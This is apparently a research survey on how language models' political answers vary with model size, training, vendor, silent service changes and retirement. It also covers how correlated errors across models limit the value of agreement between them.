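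Only a few models went into these averages, and the two in the middle group, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, were also the only reasoning models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues also found a consistent shift with size in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven open-weight models in 14 languages. But an increase in size would predict a move to the left, so it does not explain why Aksoy and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found a move to the right. Scores can also change substantially without a change in size. In Fan and colleagues' audit, the average move was still 7.7 points when the number of parameters stayed about the same.

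A model may answer differently if it reasons through a question first, even if its knowledge stays the same. Vasilyev had Claude Opus 5 score presidential actions at two levels of reasoning effort. The scores differed by 0.38 points on a scale from −5 to +5, about as much as between two runs at the same setting. Scores from different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Both settings were high, so this is weak evidence about the difference between some reasoning and none. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's test with prime numbers, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March GPT-4's accuracy from 60 to 84 percent, but made no difference to the June snapshot, which did not follow the request.

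A change in refusal policy is the easiest explanation to check, provided that the researchers kept the refusals in their data. If the older and newer models agree on the questions both answer and differ only in which ones they refuse, the difference in refusals explains the change in the average. Refusals were the most obvious change for GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only part of the change for Grok.

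After producing a base model, a vendor trains it further to follow instructions and to prefer some kinds of answers to others. Barmettler considers this further training the leading explanation for the models' shared tendencies, citing research in which base models start near the center and move left when they learn to follow instructions. However, Faulborn and colleagues found that a base model's apparent position can depend on a few words in the prompt. Averaging such results can produce a centrist score even if the model rarely gives centrist answers. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, reduced this instability by including people's survey answers in the prompt as examples. They also found that instruction training can change the direction of a model's bias.

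Experiments can isolate the effect of further training by changing only that stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained models on preference data that favored either supportive or opposing answers. With data that favored opposition, the share of supportive answers on climate change fell by 41 percentage points under one training method and by 17 under another. A large shift can therefore occur without a new base model or new facts, and its size can depend on the training method. Timoneda notes that a vendor can repeat this stage with new data and new rules for each release, at much lower cost than training a model from scratch.

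**Company choices.** Metaxa and Engler list several political aims that vendors have stated for their models, including Anthropic's goal of "political even-handedness" and OpenAI's that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Some vendors also publish their own bias scores for successive releases. A stated aim makes it more plausible that a particular shift was deliberate, but does not prove it. The evidence is strongest for Grok's answer about Western civilization, because Musk had publicly promised to change it. No comparable evidence links the gradual drift reported in *Changing Tunes* to a decision.

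These causes can also work together. A company's decision may take effect through new training data or a stricter refusal policy, and outsiders usually see only the answers. They can vary the reasoning setting, compare models of different sizes from one open-weight generation, and separate refusals from stated positions, but they cannot rerun a vendor's training with only one factor changed.

### After a model is retired

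All of these checks require access to the old model. Vendors eventually withdraw their models, and after that nobody outside the company can ask a new question, try another wording or collect more answers to the same question. Grok 3 is no longer available, and Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations had been saved.

Researchers can rescore saved answers with a better judge or a different rule for refusals, as Timoneda did by having GPT-5.5 score both versions. They can also put the same prompts to every later model. If the archive includes repeats, they can calculate the old model's noise floor years afterwards. Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their prompts and both snapshots' replies, so anyone can check how they counted a refusal.

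An archive can't show how a model would have answered under conditions nobody tested. Every user in Timoneda's February conversations stated their views, so Grok 3's answer to a user who didn't is lost. Archives are also much less useful if they contain only totals. Fan and colleagues stored the number of correct answers for each model and test, but not the individual answers, so their data can't show whether a stable score hides many changes in both directions, as GPT-3.5's exam results did. Those answers can still be regenerated, because the models are open-weight and anyone with a copy can run them again.

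Researchers have to collect a closed model's answers before the vendor retires it. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project does this by querying models on hundreds of topics every week, which can also reveal changes that happen without a new release. A useful record contains the full text of every reply, including refusals, along with the exact prompt, snapshot identifier, date, settings and any search results.

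Regular collection also lets researchers compare models that were never available at the same time. If model A overlaps with B, and B with C, a researcher can add the change from A to B to the change from B to C. The uncertainty grows with each link. If each comparison has an independent standard error of 0.03, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.06, and a drift of 0.10 that would be clear in a single comparison is no longer statistically significant. The questions and the scoring must also stay the same throughout. Saving the judge's instructions and using a judge model that anyone can download help keep the scoring the same, because vendors also retire models used as judges.

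## Changes that happen under an unchanged model name

A vendor can also change a service's answers without releasing a new model or changing the displayed model name. Researchers who assume that the same name means the same system may then mistake the change for noise or for a difference between vendors.

### Where a change can happen

Besides pointing an alias to a newer snapshot, a vendor can rewrite the system prompt, route more questions to a faster model, tighten a filter or replace the search tool. Metaxa and Engler also list unannounced further training. Some vendors move users to a new version of an app in phases, so two people may use different systems under one name on the same day.

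Researchers can narrow down the source by sending the same questions through several routes at once.

| What shifts | Likely source | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The alias, but not the dated snapshot behind it | The alias now points to a different snapshot | Routing that applies only to the alias |
| The app, but not the programming interface | The app's system prompt, routing, filters or search | A new model that the vendor put into the app first |
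| Only models that search the web | New search results or a new search tool | Longer replies that run into a length limit |
| Political answers, but not control questions on arithmetic or medicine | A new rule or filter for political topics | Political replies are more open-ended, so any small change affects them more |
| Models from several vendors on the same day | The researchers' own software | Major news, if the models can search |

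Researchers can also ask the same questions every day and plot the daily averages. Noise scatters the points around one level, gradual drift makes them trend up or down, and a change in the service usually produces a lasting step. A single measurement before and another after cannot distinguish these patterns.

### Daily questions during the 2024 US election

Cen and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, they put 573 questions, each in 22 versions, to 12 models almost every day. Eight models had no web access, and one from Perplexity did. The researchers built the other three by adding Google searches to models they were also testing without search.

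In the models without web access, the researchers found abrupt changes on three dates. The change on October 2 appeared only in GPT-4o and is clearly explained by OpenAI moving the alias from the May 13 snapshot to the August 6 snapshot. The researchers could not explain the changes on September 3 and September 24.

The September 3 step appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers queried one of the affected models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by its dated snapshot, so an alias update can't be the cause there. Two competing vendors are also unlikely to have changed their models on the same day by coincidence. A change in the researchers' software seems at least as plausible, especially since they switched to a different Perplexity model on that date.

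On September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers to questions about the campaign but not to the control questions, whose answers the campaign should not affect. The model had no web access, so news can't explain the change. It had declined to predict how the vote would split by income. A day later it still declined, but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. A new election safeguard might produce such a pattern, but so might any small change in the service, if open-ended questions about predictions are more sensitive to it than questions about the past.

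Some of the apparent stability came from the study's design. To save money, the researchers cut off every reply after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Models with search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it. These unfinished replies resembled each other, which probably explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed none of the abrupt changes when it had search. The cutoff may also have created the abrupt change in GPT-4o with search around October 11, when more of its replies were incomplete. Similar studies could check for this by plotting the daily share of replies that hit the length limit alongside the answers.

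These results cover only the programming interface, because chatbot apps strictly limited the number of questions and the researchers saw no easy way to keep earlier chats from affecting later ones.

### Thirty days in the chatbot apps

Vasilyev used the chatbot apps and asked far fewer questions. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, he had five chatbot configurations rate 55 items twice a day, for a total of 16,500 ratings. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The items were the 40 presidential actions described earlier, scored from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms, such as term limits for Supreme Court justices, scored from 1 to 5. Each run used a new temporary chat.

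The table gives the average absolute differences between scores for the presidential actions.

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day, identical prompt | 0.27–0.39 for Claude and Gemini, 0.55 for Mistral |
| Extra difference between consecutive days, when the order of the items also changed | 0.08–0.20 |
| Further increase between answers 1 day apart and answers 25 days apart | 0.06–0.14, except for Mistral |
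| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different models, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

The jump between consecutive days is at least as large as most of the drift over the following weeks. Vasilyev attributes the jump to the new order of the items, because it appeared in every configuration and one more day of news should hardly affect the judgment of an action taken years ago. The design can't fully confirm this, since both runs on a given day used the same order and the order changed every day. Running a second, reshuffled list each day would have separated the effect of the order from that of the date. Without that second list, a researcher who used the same-day difference as the noise floor would find "drift" between almost any two days.

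Except for Mistral, scores changed less over 25 days than from one model to another. The range of 0.67 to 0.88 includes comparisons between Sonnet and Opus, which come from the same vendor, so it does not reflect only differences between vendors.

Outright contradictions were rare. When two different configurations judged the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in 4.3 percent of pairs, ranging from 1.3 to 7.3 percent depending on which configurations were compared. Gemini gave opposite signs in almost 4 percent of pairs even when given the same prompt twice in a row, so some of its contradictions with other models were probably noise. The Claude configurations gave opposite signs on a repeated prompt in less than 1 percent of pairs.

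All five configurations gave Obama's actions the highest average effect, followed by Biden's, then those of Trump's first term, then those of his second. They also gave similar reasons. Vasilyev tested whether text similarity could match one model's short comments on an action to another model's comments on the same action. The average score was 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance gives about 0.025. Shared topic words account for part of that score.

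The prompt named the administration behind each action, and Vasilyev did not test whether leaving out the name would change the scores. The agreement could therefore reflect a shared reaction to the names as well as to the policies. Vasilyev also used only one prompt for each list, in English, and there are no reference answers to check the scores against.

### Three changes in one month

Vasilyev found three changes in the services during those 30 days. One left a small trace in the app, one showed up when Vasilyev asked the model about itself, and one was visible only in the scores.

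**Mistral.** On September 27, the app's incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of its app in phases. Its documentation says the old Think mode was based on the Magistral reasoning models but doesn't say which model the new version uses.

| Measure | September 13–26 | September 27–October 12 |
|---|---|---|
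| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in action scores, from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Difference between the two runs on a day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the average of the other four configurations | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The new system was more cautious, more consistent and closer to the other chatbots on the presidential actions. On the reforms, its distance from the others stayed at 0.75.

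This single step also explains why Mistral appeared to drift steadily. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the change, compared with half of the pairs 10 days apart and all of the pairs 16 or more days apart. The average difference therefore rises with the gap between days even if the service changed only once, which looks like gradual drift when differences are charted by gap. The step is visible when they are charted by date.

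**Claude Opus 5.** On five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, Opus 5 gave more neutral answers at both reasoning effort settings, which suggests a shared cause. The share of actions scored zero reached 8 percent at the lower setting and 14 percent at the higher one, up from 0.3 and 2.5 percent on the other days before September 22. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became twice as common. The shift ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause remains unknown.

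**Claude Sonnet 5.** Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data end. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on September 18–21 and 23–24 it answered August 2026. On those six days, it wrote longer comments, rated the reforms as less beneficial and less contested, and gave more actions a score of zero. The size of its action scores and its confidence in them did not change significantly. The answers on those days did not come from Sonnet 5.5 as later released, because that model gave June 2026 as its cutoff.

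The model's stated cutoff changed on the same days as its answers, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A stated cutoff alone does not identify a model, because models are often wrong about themselves.

### Testing Sonnet's six days

Six unusual days could be chance, because the length of the comments varies from day to day anyway. Vasilyev checked this with an exact permutation test, which works as follows for comment length:

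1. Calculate the average comment length for each day. Leave out September 28, when Sonnet gave both cutoff dates, so that 29 days remain.
2. Compare the groups. The six "August" days average 82.5 characters and the 23 "January" days average 71.0, a difference of 11.5.
3. Suppose that nothing about the service differed on the August days. Any other six days could then equally well have carried the label. The number of ways to choose six days out of 29 is 29! / (6! × 23!) = 475,020.
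4. Calculate the difference for every one of those choices.
5. Count the choices that give a difference of at least 11.5 characters in either direction, and divide by 475,020. The result is the p-value.

| Measure | August days | January days | p-value | Choices at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment length, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 | below 0.0001 | fewer than 48 |
| How contested the reforms are, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.78 | below 0.0001 | fewer than 48 |
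| Reform score, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 | about 190 |
| Share of actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.0203 | about 9,600 |

The last result would be weak evidence on its own, because Vasilyev compared at least six measures and one of them could easily reach 0.02 by chance.

The test assumes that the days are interchangeable, which is doubtful here because neighboring days may resemble each other and the six August days all fall within one week. A stricter test would shift the six days together along the calendar, keeping their spacing and wrapping around at the end. That allows only 29 positions, so the p-value could not fall below 1/29, or about 0.03.

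The results from September 22 are better evidence than the small p-values. On that day, in the middle of the episode, Sonnet again gave January as its cutoff, and both the comment length and the ratings of how contested the reforms are returned to their usual levels. Both moved away from those levels again the next day. A slow trend or a week of unusual news would not produce that pattern. The evidence is also stronger because the labels came from a separate question rather than from the scores.

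For Opus, Vasilyev had found the five unusual days by looking at the scores, so testing those days against the rest would have been circular. Even among 30 random numbers, the five lowest will test as significantly lower than the others. Vasilyev instead compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onwards, a division that did not depend on the scores. The first group included four ordinary days, which weakened the contrast, but 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5 percent level. For Opus and Mistral, there are millions of possible ways to divide the days, so the test used a random sample of a million.

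The three changes were discovered only afterward, and smaller ones may have gone unnoticed. The study also covered only a month, and three of its five configurations came from Anthropic, so it can't show how often such changes happen across the industry.

### Refusals of ordinary text

A vendor can also change what a model refuses to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. AI Watchman asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Since the wording comes from an encyclopedia, a refusal should reflect the topic more than the tone. In September 2025, the average refusal rate ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek's model in between.

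Two increases in refusal rates stood out. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. The abortion increase came from only two pages, and the Israel increase from at most four, because no topic has more than ten.

GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion had also risen. AI Watchman normally sends each page once per round, so the researchers followed up by sending some pages 100 times each. The model openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". The regular rounds had recorded no refusal of "Anti-abortion movements", but the model refused it 75 times in the follow-up, a rate at which a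 single query would still miss the refusal one time in four.

The follow-up makes it very unlikely that the refusals were random slips. It is weaker evidence that refusals increased, because nobody had sent the same pages 100 times before September. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals on abortion "did likely increase".

The cause is harder still to establish, even though Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week and ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news in August. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories in several models, so some of those series will jump in any given month, and a search of the news will often turn up a related event. The timing is also imprecise because the system queried the models every two weeks and each round took about ten days.

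Measured refusals can fall without a model becoming more willing to answer. AI Watchman recognizes most refusals by set phrases, such as "I can't repeat", and detecting GPT-5's refusals required an almost entirely new list. AI Watchman also doesn't count replies that avoid the request without openly refusing. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan in English. In April it replied with text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", so AI Watchman counted one fewer refusal.

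### Drift under a fixed identifier

Querying a fixed model version, such as a dated one, avoids alias updates, but other parts of the service can still change. Anthropic says it does not update the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or configuration of an existing model identifier. It says the surrounding software, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change, which may cause "minor differences".

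A supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), a study of moral dilemmas, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in June with its answers seven weeks later, using the same identifier, prompts and route to the model. With reasoning switched off, a measure of how much the order of the options affected the answers shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of how much the answers depended on whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care. At the low reasoning setting, it wrote out some reasoning in 59 percent of replies in June and in none in August.

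The estimate that the order effect halved is rough and based on 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave reductions of 41 to 48 percent. Huang could not tell which part of the service had changed. Other models were steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5 percent of identical prompts four weeks apart, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 98.8 percent two weeks apart. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched on only 85.6 percent of prompts within two weeks, but Huang attributes this largely to ordinary variation between runs.

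These dilemmas are value questions, so the effects may differ in size on political-factual questions. But there too, if a model's preference for options in a certain position weakens between two surveys, its answers can shift even though its stance hasn't. Huang recommends repeating a matched part of the earlier collection before merging data from different dates, and reporting how much the results changed.

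The software researchers use to reach a model can also affect its answers. By default, Anthropic's command-line program sent each dilemma with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. An update to such a program could change the answers without any change at the vendor's end, so researchers should record the program's version along with the model's identifier.

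### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits are no longer enough and that researchers need permanent systems that question many models every day or week. The studies above support this. If Vasilyev had tested Mistral only once in early September and once in October, the result would have looked like ordinary drift, and a test on September 22 alone would have missed the episodes in both Claude models. Metaxa helped build AI Watchman and so has a stake in the argument, but Vasilyev reached similar results independently, as did Cen and colleagues.

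Cost is the most immediate obstacle. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 over four months, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year on two OpenAI models and DeepSeek would cost $11,180 to $14,300, with each page sent once. Sending each page 15 to 25 times, as Metaxa and Engler recommend, would raise that to roughly $170,000 to $360,000.

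Much of that expense comes from having models repeat whole encyclopedia pages. One round takes about 19 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens. A round of 200 short factual questions, each asked 20 times, would need about 1.2 million tokens in total at 300 tokens per question and answer. Reasoning models would use more, but many research groups can afford a small core of questions asked many times. The core questions need to be repeated from the start, but researchers could add more questions and repeats whenever the core shows a sudden change, as Dai and colleagues did for abortion.

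Metaxa and Engler also expect some companies to take legal action against researchers, and they call for laws that protect independent audits.

Asking questions frequently can show when answers changed and by how much, and comparing routes can suggest which part of the service changed. But more data would not by itself show why the change happened. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that their examples "cannot prove a definitive causal link" to company decisions. Outsiders explained the GPT-4o change because the alias and its snapshots had public names. If vendors published dated logs of changes to system prompts, filters and routing, researchers could check many other changes in the same way.

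## Differences and agreement between vendors

Comparing models from different vendors is harder than comparing one vendor's models over time, because different vendors' models differ in training text, later training, instructions and refusal rules all at once. Published comparisons differ on which vendor's model is the most balanced. When models from different vendors give the same answer, they may be repeating the same mistake.

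### Thirty words on American politics

Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, June 2026) tested models from six companies. The 30 questions, written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, are largely about values, such as whether to abolish the Electoral College. Each model had to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

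GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (from the right-wing social network Gab), 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, Claude in 57 and GPT-5.5 in 17. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer, Claude and Gemini in none, and Grok in more than any other model.

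With 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok equals one answer, while the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is much larger. Schaul asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable across those runs.

OpenAI could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* tested that objection by repeating the experiment with two of the models and removing the conditions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

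| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% | 37 |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45 |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% | 25 |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 16 |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One example was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. GPT-5.5 is the more one-sided model in every row, but the size of the vendor difference depends on the task.

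The scoring rule affects the results as much as the prompt does. In the last row, 15.8 percent of GPT-5.5's answers left out right-leaning arguments, yet *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of the same answers. For Claude, the two figures were 0 and 29.5 percent. An answer can present both sides and still recommend one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did this rescoring, and they come from the same two vendors as the models they scored.

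### 148,302 texts on Swedish issues

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks instead of questions. They combined 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election campaign with 77 tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). They sent each of the resulting 24,717 prompts once to each model between July 30 and August 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts by how far they supported or opposed the proposal. The researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human coders.

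With neutral framing, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. The same was true of 43 issues for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts gave only arguments in favor.

No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, and the neutral prompts may have encouraged this. The paper's example is a prompt for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that readily argues for whatever the prompt names would appear to support many causes. This could explain part of Grok's score on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, which was +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other models averaged −0.03. But it cannot explain why Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, where the others averaged +0.83.

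GPT mostly supported the same proposals as Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, but more weakly, while Grok ranked the proposals differently. GPT's scores across the issues correlated at 0.77 on average with those of the other models, slightly below the 0.79 to 0.82 for those four. Grok's average correlation was 0.63 because of its different ranking.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) places most of the six models it tested near the center of Swedish politics. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure also favors some parties, because each party's position had to be −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored zero on everything would be closest to whichever party had the mildest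 positions. Some of the models' apparent centrism may reflect balanced texts more than centrist views.

### Opposite results for the same vendor

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. The Swedish texts could be up to about 1,000 tokens long, while the Post's word limit and other instructions made GPT-5.5 far more one-sided. The language and issues also differed, and the model may have too, because Bruinsma and colleagues used OpenAI's "GPT Chat Latest" alias.

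The two results for Grok conflict less than they seem to, because an average over many topics hides differences between them. Grok gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones overall, but The Decoder notes that it took only the right-leaning side on transgender rights, much as it did in Sweden.

Two tests by AI companies, which used different methods, gave Gemini models very different scores. Vetto had a simulated user talk politics with each model for 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 met Vetto's standard for neutrality in 72 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic compared how models handled paired requests from opposing sides, and eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives scores from 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66 percent for Llama 4.

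| Test | What counted as balanced | Most balanced | Least balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Both sides' arguments in 30 words | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Neutral texts on most issues | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
| Vetto | Staying neutral in a long conversation | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic, from eWeek | Equal treatment of paired requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 |

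Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in one row and last in another. A model can list both sides when asked a single question and still give in when a user keeps pushing. Anyone who claims that one vendor is more neutral than another therefore has to specify the task.

### Questionnaires and political figures

Models look more alike on questionnaires. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave three political quizzes to 26 models, ten times each, and tested seven models with ten different introductions. The combined list has 33 entries, though two models appear twice. On the Political Compass Test, 96.3 percent of the models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

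In the test with seven models, differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variance in the reported scores, and the introductions accounted for less than 2 percent. The quiz statements themselves never changed, so this result is consistent with the earlier evidence that wording matters. In an analysis of 26 models that also labeled the political slant of 1,063 news articles, quiz scores did not significantly predict labeling errors, although a sample this small could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a vendor difference on a quiz is poor evidence of a difference in other tasks.

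*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Buyl and colleagues, had models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations instead of answering quiz questions. American models differed in how far their descriptions reflected progressive values, and Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one. Those models are now out of date, but models from different vendors can still treat political leaders in similar ways. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found leading chatbots far more willing to criticize democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

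### Where vendor differences come from

Vendors choose their own training data, but they draw on much of the same internet. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on those chatbots' outputs. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

Sakhawat and colleagues compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training, the further training a base model receives. The 70-billion-parameter version moved from −0.49 to −4.24 on the Political Compass economic axis, a large shift to the left, while the 8-billion version moved only from −0.62 to −0.99. Both became less libertarian on the social axis. The same vendor's post-training can evidently affect two models quite differently. In work cited by *We're Cooked!* (2026), Bladon and Bent trace much of the bias on geopolitical questions to post-training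 and report that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

**Refusals and missing answers.** In the Swedish study, refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Mistral to 2.9 percent for DeepSeek, too low to explain the main differences. Refusals can affect other comparisons much more. Gemini, for example, refused nearly all the short Swiss referendum questions. Technical limits can also cause missing answers that look like refusals. DeepSeek returned no text for 7 percent of the Swedish prompts, nearly always because it had reached the length limit.

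According to Harrison (2025), the Stanford researchers behind the Post's questions found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. The Post's test and the Swedish one both used APIs, so neither included the system prompts of the vendors' apps.

Researchers can test some of these causes by comparing the app with the programming interface and by giving every vendor's model the same system prompt. Testing several models from each vendor would also help. Both studies used one per company, so their results could reflect either a vendor's policy or a quirk of one release. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were 1.8 points apart on the Political Compass economic axis in English in the comparison of generations described earlier.

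### Shared mistakes

When five chatbots from five companies give the same answer to a factual question, it is reasonable to treat their answers as five separate pieces of evidence only if the chatbots tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice exam questions. They took every pair of models and looked only at the questions both got wrong. On a set with four options, 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, when random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a harder set with up to ten options, 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. (These are rates of agreement, so 60 percent does not mean a correlation of 0.6.)

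Models from different vendors agreed on wrong answers only a little less than models from the same vendor. The difference was 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different vendors.

Using a stricter measure on 130 models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models from different developers became more alike as they became more capable. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure corrects for chance agreement, but it bases that correction on the models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

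Judge models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41 percent). A political comparison that uses one vendor's model as the judge could have the same problem.

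More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

How much of this agreement comes from shared training is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that models may get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. When the paper's analysis accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and turned slightly negative for some pairs of models. But difficulty had to be estimated from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same misconception, the analysis will classify the question as hard and won't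 count the shared error as excess agreement. The paper concludes that its data cannot settle which explanation is right.

The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to believe a unanimous answer, because five models that give the same wrong answer are equally misleading whether the question was hard or they all learned the error from one website.

### How many opinions five models are worth

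Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose each of n models has the same error rate p. If their errors were independent, the share of models that are wrong would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent models that would produce the same variance.

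Five models whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models (n_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5). Adding models hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

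*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent opinions. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

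The correlation r has to be between the models' errors, because accurate models give correlated answers just by being right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which gives 1.6 effective opinions, but that figure is for their answers, not their errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' judgments overlap, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors even without any common training.

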